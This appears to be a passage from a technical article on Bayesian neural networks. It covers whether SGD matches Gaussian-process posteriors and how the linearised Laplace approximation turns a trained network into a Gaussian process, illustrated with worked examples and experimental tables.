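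They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a small test set, usually of 100 examples. To estimate how often SGD finds each function, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, usually stopping as soon as a network classified the whole training set correctly. They took the Bayesian probabilities from the NNGP posterior. With squared loss they could sample from it directly, but with cross-entropy loss they needed a further approximation, expectation propagation.

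In one experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 digits, using squared loss. They sampled a million labellings of 100 test images from SGD and a million from the Gaussian process. Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings, 913 appeared in both samples. These had 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process, and a labelling's two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

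The NTK distribution, which should describe gradient descent in very wide networks, matched SGD less well. The labellings it produced accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the theory's infinitely small learning rate may be responsible.

This experiment compares labels, so it gives little evidence about whether an ensemble has the right error bars. The digits task is also easy, and two accurate classifiers will agree on most images whatever their training method. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the average error rose to 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The labellings that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability, but only 24.3% of SGD's.

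They conclude that the prior over functions, more than any special property of SGD, explains why networks generalise. They argue informally that if a function occupies a much larger volume of parameter space, training is also likely to reach it from more starting points.

### Later tests without the infinite-width estimate

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that an argument based on infinite width does not directly apply to practical networks. The volume hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that do not. If it holds, settings sampled at random from those that fit should generalise about as well as those found by SGD.

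Earlier tests had disagreed. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics on larger datasets and found that typical networks that fit the data often generalised as well as SGD-trained ones or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that dataset size explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images, and used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues had seen a similar trend, with SGD and the posterior agreeing more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 digits.

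*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives weaker support. It estimates that networks trained to generalise badly occupy less volume than those that generalise well, but does not treat this as a decisive test. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports counterexamples to the related idea that a solution's volume indicates how well it generalises.

More data may not always close the gap. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices must match a partly known matrix. It proves that randomly sampling weights that fit the known entries fails to generalise when the network is wide compared with its depth, although gradient descent can succeed. The Gaussian process limit makes this failure plausible for two linear layers, because the entries of the product become independent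 Gaussians as the hidden layer widens. Observing some entries then gives no information about the rest. The NTK between different entries is also zero in this limit, so gradient descent can fill in the missing entries only if training changes the kernel.

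## How is a trained network of ordinary size turned into a Gaussian process?

A single trained network of any width gives a Gaussian process after two approximations. We replace its posterior over parameters with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters, and we replace the network with its linearisation there. The result is the linearised Laplace approximation, which Antorán Cabiscol traces back to work by David MacKay in 1992. The steps are:

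1. Train the network to a MAP estimate θ_MAP.
2. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on θ_MAP, whose covariance is the inverse curvature of the loss there (the Laplace approximation).
3. Replace the curvature with the generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix, which needs only first derivatives of the network.
4. Replace the network with its linearisation at θ_MAP.
5. Use the pushforward theorem to read off the mean f(x, θ_MAP) and the covariance J(x)ΣJ(x′)ᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the Gaussian over parameters.

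### From the training loss to a Gaussian

Suppose training minimises

L(θ) = ℓ(y₁, f(x₁, θ)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ, θ)) + |θ|²/(2s²)

where ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of one target. The last term is the regulariser. It corresponds to an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s² on every parameter, so L is the negative log posterior apart from a constant. Many programs average the loss over the n examples instead of adding it up, and the regulariser's coefficient, called weight decay, is then 1/(ns²). With 50,000 images, a weight decay of 0.0005 corresponds to a prior variance of 0.04.

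At θ_MAP the gradient of L is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(θ) ≈ L(θ_MAP) + (θ − θ_MAP)ᵀH(θ − θ_MAP)/2

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ_MAP. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−L), so the approximation is the Gaussian N(θ_MAP, H⁻¹).

This Gaussian describes the posterior only near one trained solution. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) stresses that the Gaussian shape comes from cutting off the Taylor expansion, and that the true posterior may have many peaks. Antorán Cabiscol points to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which says that posteriors become Gaussian as data accumulate. But its usual form requires the data to single out one parameter vector, and a network's symmetries prevent this.

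### The term that the GGN matrix drops

By the chain rule, one observation contributes the following to the Hessian of a network with a single output:

J(x)ᵀΛJ(x) + g∇²f(x, θ)

Here g and Λ are the first and second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the network's output, and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The GGN matrix keeps the first term and drops the second. Adding the prior's contribution gives the precision matrix of the Gaussian over parameters:

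A = JᵀΛJ + I/s²

In this formula, J stacks the Jacobians at all the training inputs, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The covariance Σ is A⁻¹.

The network f = w₁w₂x shows the difference. As before, both weights have standard normal priors, and we observe y = 1 at x = 1 with noise variance 1/9. One of the two MAP estimates is (0.943, 0.943), where the output at x = 1 is 8/9. The Jacobian there is (0.943, 0.943), the slope g is 9(8/9 − 1) = −1, and Λ is 9. The GGN term is therefore [8, 8; 8, 8] and the dropped term is [0, −1; −1, 0]. With the prior included,

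H = [9, 7; 7, 9] and A = [9, 8; 8, 9]

Along the direction (1, −1), which raises one weight and lowers the other, H has curvature 2 and A has curvature 1. Moving in this direction changes the product w₁w₂ only to second order. The GGN matrix omits that change, so only the prior's curvature remains in A.

Dropping the term avoids computing the network's second derivatives and ensures that the covariance is valid. At (0.3, 0.3), which training might pass through, the full Hessian has curvature −5.57 along (1, 1), so its inverse would give a negative variance. The GGN has curvature 2.62 in the same direction. In their paper on *laplax*, a software package for Laplace approximations, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) note that a strictly convex regulariser guarantees a valid covariance at any parameter vector.

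The dropped term is zero if the network fits every target perfectly or if its second derivatives are zero. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer reject the first justification because a perfect fit is unrealistic and suggests overfitting, and they prefer the second. A linearised network's second derivatives are zero, so the GGN matrix is the exact curvature of its loss at θ_MAP. On this view, using the GGN matrix means replacing the network with a linear model.

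### A linear model with the same posterior

Khan and colleagues proved that N(θ_MAP, A⁻¹) is the exact posterior of a linear regression model. The model is

ỹ = J(x)θ + ε

where the Jacobian is the one at θ_MAP, θ has the original prior N(0, s²I), and the noise ε has variance 1/Λ. The inputs are the original training inputs, but the targets are new:

ỹᵢ = J(xᵢ)θ_MAP − gᵢ/Λᵢ

With squared loss, −gᵢ/Λᵢ is the residual yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ_MAP), so each new target is J(xᵢ)θ_MAP plus the network's error on that example.

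The proof takes a few lines. The posterior precision of this linear model is JᵀΛJ + I/s², which is A. Its posterior mean is A⁻¹JᵀΛỹ, and substituting the new targets gives

JᵀΛỹ = JᵀΛJθ_MAP − Jᵀg

where g is the vector of slopes. The gradient of L is zero at θ_MAP, so Jᵀg + θ_MAP/s² = 0. Replacing −Jᵀg with θ_MAP/s² turns the right-hand side into Aθ_MAP, and the posterior mean is A⁻¹Aθ_MAP = θ_MAP.

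With the theorem, adding an observation takes little computation, because updating a linear model requires no retraining. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) applies this to full conformal prediction, which builds an interval by refitting the model with each candidate target at the new input. A Gaussian update of the linear model replaces each refit.

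### Restoring the network's own prediction

The linear model has no constant term and its posterior mean is θ_MAP, so its mean prediction is J(x)θ_MAP. This generally differs from the network's prediction. In the example, the new target is 17/9 and the linear model predicts 16/9 at x = 1, twice the network's output of 8/9. The factor is 2 because the output is a product of two weights, so scaling both by c multiplies the output by c², whose derivative at c = 1 is 2. For a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, J(x)θ_MAP is L times the network's output.

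Khan and colleagues correct for this by converting predictions of ỹ back to predictions of y, which in regression means adding f(x, θ_MAP) − J(x)θ_MAP. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer instead keep the constant terms of the linearisation from the start, so the linear model gives the network's own output at θ_MAP. When θ has distribution N(θ_MAP, A⁻¹), the pushforward theorem gives a Gaussian process with

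mean f(x, θ_MAP)

covariance J(x)A⁻¹J(x′)ᵀ

In the example, the mean at x = 1 is 8/9 and the variance is 16/153, or about 0.105.

One could also draw parameters from the same Gaussian and run the original network, which generally gives a different predictive distribution. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer object that this combines the posterior of the linearised model with the predictions of the original network. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) also presents the linearised prediction as a change made for consistency. Consistency alone does not show that the linearised predictions are closer to those of the exact posterior, which has to be tested by experiment.

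### The same calculation over functions

We can reach the same Gaussian process without forming a matrix over parameters. Under the prior N(0, s²I), the linearised network is a Gaussian process with

mean m(x) = f(x, θ_MAP) − J(x)θ_MAP

kernel k(x, x′) = s²J(x)J(x′)ᵀ

The kernel is the neural tangent kernel at the trained parameters, multiplied by the prior variance. For regression, conditioning on the original targets gives, with K and k⋆ defined as before,

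mean of f(x⋆) = f(x⋆, θ_MAP)

variance of f(x⋆) = k(x⋆, x⋆) − k⋆ᵀ(K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹k⋆

The variance agrees with J(x⋆)A⁻¹J(x⋆)ᵀ by the matrix identity for linear models, with Λ⁻¹ in place of σ²I.

In the example, the kernel is (16/9)xx′ and the prior mean is −(8/9)x, which slopes the wrong way. The original network outputs zero when both weights are zero, but its linearisation at θ_MAP does not. The observation corrects the mean at x = 1 to

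−8/9 + (16/17)(1 + 8/9) = 8/9

and reduces the variance from 16/9 to 16/153, as on the parameter route.

This prior is unusual because its kernel depends on the training data through θ_MAP. The calculation therefore uses the data twice, first to find the Jacobian and then to update the linear model. Antorán Cabiscol finds it somewhat surprising that this does not make the error bars too small. He suggests the reason is that training minimises the network's own loss and does not tune the Jacobian to maximise the linear model's marginal likelihood.

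### Variational inference gives a sequence of Gaussian processes

Khan and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for variational inference with a full-covariance Gaussian. At each iteration, their algorithm draws a parameter vector from the current Gaussian, computes the Jacobian there, and updates the mean and precision using the GGN approximation. The new Gaussian is the exact posterior of a linear model with that Jacobian.

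The prior of this linear model combines the current Gaussian with the original prior. For step size β, the precision of the combined prior is 1 − β times the current precision plus β times the original prior precision. The noise variance is 1/(βΛ), so a small step gives the data little weight. Each iteration is therefore equivalent to Gaussian process regression, but the kernel and the targets change between iterations.

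### Classification

For classification, the network's outputs are logits, which a sigmoid or softmax turns into probabilities. The construction is the same, except that the loss has a different slope and curvature. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (Immer, 2020) lists both for common likelihoods. The table gives the slopes with the sign used here.

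| Target | Slope g | Curvature Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Real number with noise variance σ² | (f − y)/σ² | 1/σ² |
| Label 0 or 1, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) | p − y | p(1 − p) |
| One of C classes, with p = softmax(f) | p − y | diag(p) − ppᵀ |
| Count with mean e^f | e^f − y | e^f |

Each training example acts like a noisy observation of the logit with noise variance 1/Λ. For a binary label, this variance is 4 if the network predicts p = 0.5 and about 101 if it predicts p = 0.99. Examples near the decision boundary therefore reduce the uncertainty about the logits most.

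With more than two classes, Λ has no inverse because each of its rows sums to zero. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first row is (0.25, −0.15, −0.10). Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a label gives no information about the logits' common level. We can avoid inverting Λ by writing (I + ΛK)⁻¹Λ in place of (K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ in the variance formula.

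Even after linearisation, the posterior of a classifier is not Gaussian. We can apply the Laplace approximation either to the parameters or to the function values at the training inputs, and both give the same Gaussian over logits. Laplace approximations in different variables generally disagree, because a nonlinear change of variables rescales the density unevenly and moves its peak. Here the function values are linear in the parameters, so both posteriors peak at the same function and have the same curvature Λ from the likelihood. Parameter directions that do not affect the training outputs keep their Gaussian prior.

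For example, suppose f = w₁w₂x is a binary classifier with prior variance 5 on each weight, and we observe label 1 at x = 1. At one of the MAP estimates, both weights are 1.18, so the logit is 1.386 and the predicted probability of label 1 is p = 0.8. The kernel at x = 1 is 13.86, and the noise variance is 1/(p(1 − p)) = 1/0.16 = 6.25. Either route gives the logit a mean of 1.386 and a variance of 4.31.

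The linearised prediction is Gaussian in the logits, as *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) also notes. The final step is to average the sigmoid or softmax over this Gaussian to get a probability. This average has no exact elementary formula, so Weber and colleagues offer sampling and analytic approximations.

| Method | Probability of label 1 at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| Network at θ_MAP, with no averaging | 0.80 |
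| Exact posterior of the linearised classifier | 0.75 |
| Laplace approximation, averaged numerically | 0.696 |
| Laplace approximation, averaged with a common formula | 0.700 |
| Laplace approximation, averaged over 100 samples | 0.696, with a standard error of 0.03 |

The common formula divides the mean logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance, and then applies the sigmoid. Its error here is smaller than the Laplace approximation's, but averaging the sigmoid over 100 sampled logits can easily give a result that is off by a few percentage points. Two programs with the same Gaussian over logits may therefore report different probabilities.

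For classification, Khan and colleagues convert predictions of ỹ back to labels, which gives a label variance of Λ + ΛJ(x)A⁻¹J(x)ᵀΛ. In this example it is 0.16 + 0.11 = 0.27, but a variable that is either 0 or 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer avoid this problem by keeping the original classification likelihood and averaging probabilities over the logits.

### What exact agreement requires

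The parameter calculation and the function calculation give the same Gaussian process if all of the following hold:

- Both linearise the network at the same parameter vector.
- Both use the same Gaussian prior, which also matches the regulariser used in training.
- The parameter calculation uses the full GGN matrix.
- The function calculation uses every training point.
- With several outputs, the function calculation keeps the covariances between them.
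- The parameter vector is a stationary point of the loss, where the gradient is zero.

The regression example shows the effect of breaking some of these conditions.

| Calculation | Mean at x = 1 | Variance at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Either one, with every condition met | 0.889 | 0.105 |
| Over parameters, with only the diagonal of the GGN matrix | 0.889 | 0.198 |
| Over functions, with the prior variance changed to 2 after training | 0.943 | 0.108 |
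| Over functions, without the observation | −0.889 | 1.778 |
| Over parameters, if training stops at (0.8, 0.8) | 0.640 | 0.102 |
| Over functions, if training stops at (0.8, 0.8) | 0.869 | 0.102 |

In practice, most function-space programs would report the network's own output as the mean in every row and use the Gaussian process only for the variance. This hides the disagreement about the mean but doesn't remove its cause.

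The conditions on the GGN matrix and the training points are hard to meet for large networks. Antorán Cabiscol worked with an image classifier that had 25 million parameters, 1.2 million training images and 1,000 outputs. The full GGN matrix would have 25 million rows, and the kernel matrix would have 1.2 billion. He used stochastic gradient descent to draw samples from the linear model's posterior without storing either matrix.

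According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), most practical Laplace methods treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. If that layer is linear, the network's output is linear in those weights, so the linearisation and the GGN matrix are exact. The equivalent Gaussian process has a smaller kernel, built only from the last layer's Jacobian. In the example, fixing w₁ and keeping w₂ uncertain reduces the variance at x = 1 from 0.105 to 0.099.

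**Several outputs.** Outputs that share hidden units have correlated logits. Suppose a network has a hidden unit h = wx and outputs a₁h and a₂h, all three weights equal 1 after training, and each weight has prior variance 1. At x = 1, each output has prior variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their difference has variance 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. Treating the outputs as independent would double this to 4, which matters because softmax probabilities depend only on such differences. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer still assume independence in their function-space experiments, because it replaces one matrix of nC rows with C matrices of n rows each.

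At the point of linearisation, the network and its linear approximation have the same outputs and the same Jacobian, so their losses have the same gradient. If θ_MAP is a stationary point for the network, it is also one for the linearised model. The linearised loss is convex for the likelihoods in the table, and with a Gaussian prior it has a single minimum, which must then be θ_MAP. If training stops before reaching a stationary point, the linearised model's minimum is somewhere else.

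In practice, training rarely ends at such a point. Antorán Cabiscol notes that gradients are noisy and that people often stop early to avoid overfitting. Many users still treat the final weights as the MAP estimate, as *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* does with pretrained weights. The linearised model then has its minimum at different weights, so its mean differs from the network's output, as in the last row of the table.

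One remedy is to continue fitting the linearised model until it reaches its own minimum. This takes a single linear solve in regression and several steps in classification. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer call this "refinement" and tested it with variational inference on eight small classification datasets. It reduced the average test loss from 0.25 to 0.15 on handwritten digits but raised it from 0.86 to 0.98 on a dataset of glass samples. Refinement also replaces the trained network's predictions with those of the linear model, so a user who keeps the original predictions is using a mean that is not the exact posterior mean.

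## When do the linearised process and the original network disagree?

The linearised process and the original network disagree when the Gaussian over parameters extends to settings where the linear approximation is poor. We can draw parameters from the Laplace Gaussian N(θ_MAP, A⁻¹) and run either the original network, which gives a sampled prediction, or the linearised network, which gives a linearised prediction. In experiments the sampled prediction is usually much worse, even though it involves one approximation fewer.

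The same thing happens in the network f = w₁w₂x from the previous section, which has a single observation, y = 1 at x = 1. Its MAP estimate is (0.943, 0.943), at which A = [9, 8; 8, 9]. Because the network has only two weights, we can find the exact posterior of the output by numerical integration.

| Prediction at x = 1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Laplace Gaussian, linearised network | 0.89 | 0.10 |
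| Laplace Gaussian, original network | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. The two weights have covariance −8/17 under the Gaussian, so the sampled mean is 8/9 − 8/17 = 0.42, less than half the observed target. Some of this error comes from the GGN matrix. With the full Hessian, the sampled prediction has mean 0.67 and variance 0.24, which are closer to the exact values but still far from them.

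### Sampled and linearised predictions in experiments

In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer made predictions with both the linearised process and the original network, using the same type of Gaussian. They tested networks with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units on the eight small datasets from their refinement tests, and convolutional networks on several image datasets. The table shows some of the results. Test loss is the average negative log probability of the correct label, so lower is better.

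| Dataset and measure | Sampled | Linearised | Trained network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digits dataset, test loss | 0.875 | 0.250 | 0.094 |
| Vehicles, test loss | 0.885 | 0.428 | 0.420 |
| Glass samples, test loss | 1.41 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 84.4% | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 21.7% | 81.4% | 80.9% |

Sampling destroyed most of what the network had learned on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. The linearised prediction had a lower test loss than the sampled one on all eight small datasets, but the trained network alone, with no error bars, beat the linearised prediction on five of them. The linearised error bars were more useful for recognising unfamiliar images. Given a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number, the linearised prediction was more uncertain about the house number 84% of the time, compared with 79% for the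 trained network and 69% for the sampled prediction.

A badly chosen prior variance could make any Laplace approximation look poor, so Immer, Korzepa and Bauer tuned the variance separately for each method on validation data. They also compared the two predictions over a range of prior variances, and the linearised one was better at every value.

Saiapin and Batselier (2026), in *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines*, found the same ordering on four regression datasets. They used tensor network kernel machines instead of neural networks. The outputs of these models are sums of products of weights, like w₁w₂x with more factors. This suggests that the trouble comes from multiplying parameters together, which neural networks also do.

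### A straight Gaussian on a curved set

In the example, all the weights that compute the function (8/9)x lie on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 8/9. At the MAP estimate, the hyperbola's tangent has direction (1, −1), and in this direction the GGN matrix leaves the standard deviation at its prior value of 1. The Gaussian therefore spreads along the tangent, while the hyperbola curves away from it. A step of one standard deviation along the tangent leads to (1.65, 0.24), where the original network's output at x = 1 is 0.39 instead of 0.89. The linearised network's output is still 0.89 there, because its Jacobian times (1, −1) is zero.

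Roy, Miani and colleagues studied this effect for networks in general in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024), and their co-author Søren Hauberg explains the argument in DTU's 2026 lecture slides, *Bayesian deep learning*. Near any parameter setting of an overparameterised network, the parameter space splits into a curved set on which the function stays the same and another on which it changes. A draw from the Gaussian has a component along each. Linearisation removes the first component because the Jacobian maps it to zero. The original network keeps that component, which moves the parameters off the curved set and changes the function.

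The problem tends to get worse as networks grow, because a larger share of the directions leave the function unchanged. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* similarly argues that each flat direction has little effect, but there are so many that together they can make the sampled error bars far too wide.

Another objection in the DTU slides is that the Gaussian gives different densities to parameter vectors that compute the same function. The exact posterior does too, because the prior density varies along the hyperbola, so this isn't a fault in itself. The Gaussian is wrong because it puts too much probability on parameters whose functions fit the data badly.

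In the geometric account, the mismatch comes from the Gaussian's shape, whereas Immer, Korzepa and Bauer attribute it to using the Gaussian with the original network. These explanations are compatible, because we can remove the mismatch either by linearising the network or by using a curved distribution over its parameters.

### Bending or shrinking the Gaussian

The simplest alternative to linearisation is to narrow the Gaussian. Dampening, an adjustment used earlier by Ritter and colleagues, can do this by shrinking the covariance. In tests by Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, the original network reached 80.8% on CIFAR-10 with dampening, but they warn that dampening can distort the posterior. Another option is to sample only along directions that leave the training predictions unchanged, as the projection posterior in the next section does.

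Riemannian methods bend the distribution instead. They measure distance by how much the posterior or the predictions change, so a sample follows a curved path that depends on the local geometry. In the example, such a path could follow the hyperbola through the points (0.943eᵗ, 0.943e⁻ᵗ), where the output stays at 8/9 for every t. These methods take a lot of computation because they need new curvature information along each path. According to the DTU slides, Riemannian diffusion, which takes many small random steps of this kind, gives better models but is "too expensive to be worth it".

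In *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, David (2025) tries a version that needs less computation. The method finds 30 directions in which the loss curves strongly, then takes a series of short steps away from the trained network while avoiding those directions. It stores 40 points along this path, including the starting point. To draw each sample, it starts from one of the stored points, adds Gaussian noise in the 30 directions, and runs the original network.

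On CIFAR-100, the method lowered the average test loss of five trained networks from 1.040 to 0.951, and the calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.013. Temperature scaling, which only divides the logits by one fitted number, reached a loss of 0.960 and a calibration error of 0.028. Deep ensembles had a much lower loss of 0.805 but require training several networks.

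The curved path contributed little to this result. In a comparison on three networks, the loss was 0.956 with the path and 0.958 when all samples started from the trained network. Recomputing the 30 directions along the path took another 89 minutes per network and lowered the loss only to 0.955. Most of the gain therefore came from sampling in a few well-constrained directions. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, temperature scaling had a lower loss and calibration error than David's method.

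### The same function can have different error bars

Linearisation removes the effect of parameter directions that leave the function unchanged, but only near the chosen parameter vector. Linearising at a different parameter vector that gives the same function can change the error bars.

The ReLU unit f(x) = c · max(0, ax) computes the same function at (a, c) = (1, 1) and (4, 1/4). For positive x, its Jacobians with respect to (a, c) at these settings are (x, x) and (x/4, 4x). With prior variance 1 on each weight, the linearised function has prior variance 2x² at the first setting and about 16x² at the second.

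The difference can remain after we update on data. Suppose we add an output bias with prior variance 1 and observe a target at x = 1 with noise variance 0.25. The posterior variance at x = 3 is then 3.9 for the first setting and 5.8 for the second.

An exact MAP estimate would determine the scale, because among all rescalings of this unit, the regulariser a² + c² is smallest when a and c are equal. But training may stop before they become equal.

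Normalisation layers cause a more serious problem. A layer such as batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by any positive number k doesn't change the output. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) points out that the regularised loss of such a network has no minimum, because reducing k always lowers the penalty without changing the fit. This means there is no MAP estimate on which to centre the Gaussian. The scale of the weights when training ends depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay, so all three can affect the error bars even if the function is the same.

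### Choosing the prior variance by marginal likelihood

The error bars also depend on the prior variance s², which users often choose by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood:

log p(y | X) ≈ log p(y | X, θ_MAP) − |θ_MAP|²/(2s²) − ½ log det(I + s²JᵀΛJ)

The second term favours a large prior variance, which makes the trained weights more probable under the prior. The third penalises a large variance because it spreads probability over functions that do not fit the data. This method needs no validation data and can choose a separate variance for each layer.

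Choosing the prior variance does not correct for the scale of the weights, and can make the difference between settings larger. For the ReLU unit without a bias, Pal and Rai (2026) derive the best prior variance exactly in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*. With one observation at x = 1 and noise variance 0.25, their formula gives 2.1 for the setting (1, 1) and 16.1 for (4, 1/4). The prior variance of the function at x = 1 is then 4.2 and 258, respectively.

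The formula also assumes that the trained weights minimise the regularised loss. Antorán and colleagues recommend replacing θ_MAP in the second term with the weights that minimise the linearised model's loss, which always exist. Finding these weights and the best prior variance requires alternating between two optimisation problems, both much easier than training the network. The Jacobian and the mean prediction still come from the trained network, so any change in test loss is due to the error bars. The table shows results with a single prior variance for all the weights.

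| Network and data | Test loss using the trained weights | Test loss using the linear model's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, digits as sets of points | 0.310 | 0.162 |
| Small residual network, digits | 0.252 | 0.017 |
| Residual network with 23 million weights, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.190 |

Training the network for longer moved the two sets of error bars further apart, even when the network had no normalisation layers.

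Antorán and colleagues also recommend a separate prior variance for each group of weights that a normalisation layer rescales. Multiplying such a group by k divides its Jacobian by k and multiplies its best prior variance by k², so s²J(x)J(x′)ᵀ stays the same. Using separate variances lowered the test loss from −1.79 to −2.24 for a network that reconstructs images from tomography measurements, but made little difference for the normalised classifiers. They could compute the full curvature matrix only for networks with up to 46,000 weights, and had to approximate it for the largest network in the table.

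### Rescaling each unit before fitting

One prior variance per layer is not enough for plain ReLU networks, because every hidden unit has its own scaling factor. Pal and Rai rescale each unit to a standard form before fitting the Gaussian. If s is the norm of the unit's incoming weights and bias, and t is the norm of its outgoing weights, the standard form satisfies

s^(1−γ) = t^γ

for a chosen γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the two norms are equal, so (4, 1/4) becomes (1, 1) and the two settings of the ReLU unit give the same error bars. In a deep network, rescaling one unit changes the norms for its neighbours, so the algorithm goes through the units repeatedly. It always converged within 200 passes in their experiments, although a proof of convergence exists only for γ = 0.5.

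One test of the method used 20 rescaled copies of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, all computing the same function. Without the standard form, the chosen prior variance varied by a factor of 4.1 across the copies, and two copies could differ by 0.26 in the probability they gave to a class. With the standard form, the differences were around one in a million.

The standard form also improved predictions for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The usual Laplace approximation had an average confidence of 53% but was right 77% of the time. Rescaling beforehand raised the average confidence to 64% and lowered the test loss from 0.877 to 0.734.

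Rescaling can change which of two networks has the higher marginal likelihood. Pal and Rai compared networks with 64 and 128 units per layer. In standard form, the narrower network had the higher marginal likelihood. After they rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one mildly, the wider network had the higher marginal likelihood in all 400 comparisons, though neither network's predictions had changed.

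For residual networks with batch normalisation, the method could be applied only to the last layer. These networks were already close to the standard form, so the method did not improve their predictions. The choice of γ also matters, because each value corresponds to a different prior. On Fashion-MNIST, the test loss ranged from 0.364 to 0.378 depending on γ. This parameter, too, is chosen by marginal likelihood, which makes the answer independent of scale but does not guarantee a good prior.

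### Checking a particular network

We can test whether the linear approximation holds over the width of the Gaussian. In *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues move the parameters by one posterior standard deviation σ_v in each direction v along an eigenvector of the curvature matrix. They then compare the first-order and second-order changes in the function:

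Q(v) = σ_v|Jv| / (½|f(θ + σ_v v) + f(θ − σ_v v) − 2f(θ)|)

where |·| measures size over a set of inputs. If Q is below 1, the second-order change is the larger one and the linear approximation is unreliable in that direction. The test takes two extra runs of the network per direction. In the example with y = 1, Q is 11 along (1, 1) and zero along (1, −1), so it correctly identifies the direction that spoils the sampled prediction.

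Their test case was a network with 18 parameters, fitted to 50 simulated velocities of stars in a galaxy to estimate a mass whose true value was 0.851. The linearised network gave an interval from 0.849 to 0.877, while sampling with the original network gave one from 0.47 to 8.50. Five of the twelve directions they had kept had Q below 1, and these five caused the wider interval. Along one of them, a step of one standard deviation either way roughly doubled the predicted velocity.

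A low Q shows that the two predictions may differ, but not which is closer to the exact posterior. The test also depends on the choice of directions. Ibata and colleagues therefore treat a low Q as a warning that the fit needs a stronger prior or further checks, and do not automatically discard the flagged directions.

In *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2026) approximate the distribution of each layer's output in turn by a mixture of Gaussian processes, rather than linearising at a single point. They bound the error in Wasserstein distance. For any chosen error above zero, their algorithm can return a mixture at least that close to the network at a finite set of inputs. The network can have any finite width, and its weights need not be independent or identically distributed.

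The network f = w₁w₂x with standard normal weights shows why a mixture can work. For a fixed w₁, the function is exactly a Gaussian process, so rounding w₁ to the nearest of ±0.45 and ±1.51 gives a mixture of four Gaussian processes. If the network and the mixture use the same w₂, their outputs at x = 1 have a root mean square difference of 0.34, so the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.34. With sixteen well-chosen values, it is at most 0.10.

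The bound of Adams and colleagues applies to whatever distribution over parameters we start with. If we start with a Laplace Gaussian, the mixture approximates the sampled prediction, including its errors. To approximate the exact predictions, we would first need a good approximation to the posterior over parameters.

### How close is the linearised prediction to the exact posterior?

Few direct comparisons exist because sampling a network's exact posterior is slow. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer made one for a classifier with two parameters, f(x) = 5 tanh(wx + b), whose data switched from label 0 to label 1 as x increased. They drew 100,000 samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approaches the exact posterior if run long enough. These samples had positive slopes w, but the Laplace Gaussian also covered negative slopes, for which the original network predicts the labels in reverse. The linearised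 network's predictions closely resembled those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while passing samples from the Laplace Gaussian through the original network gave predictions that were too uncertain.

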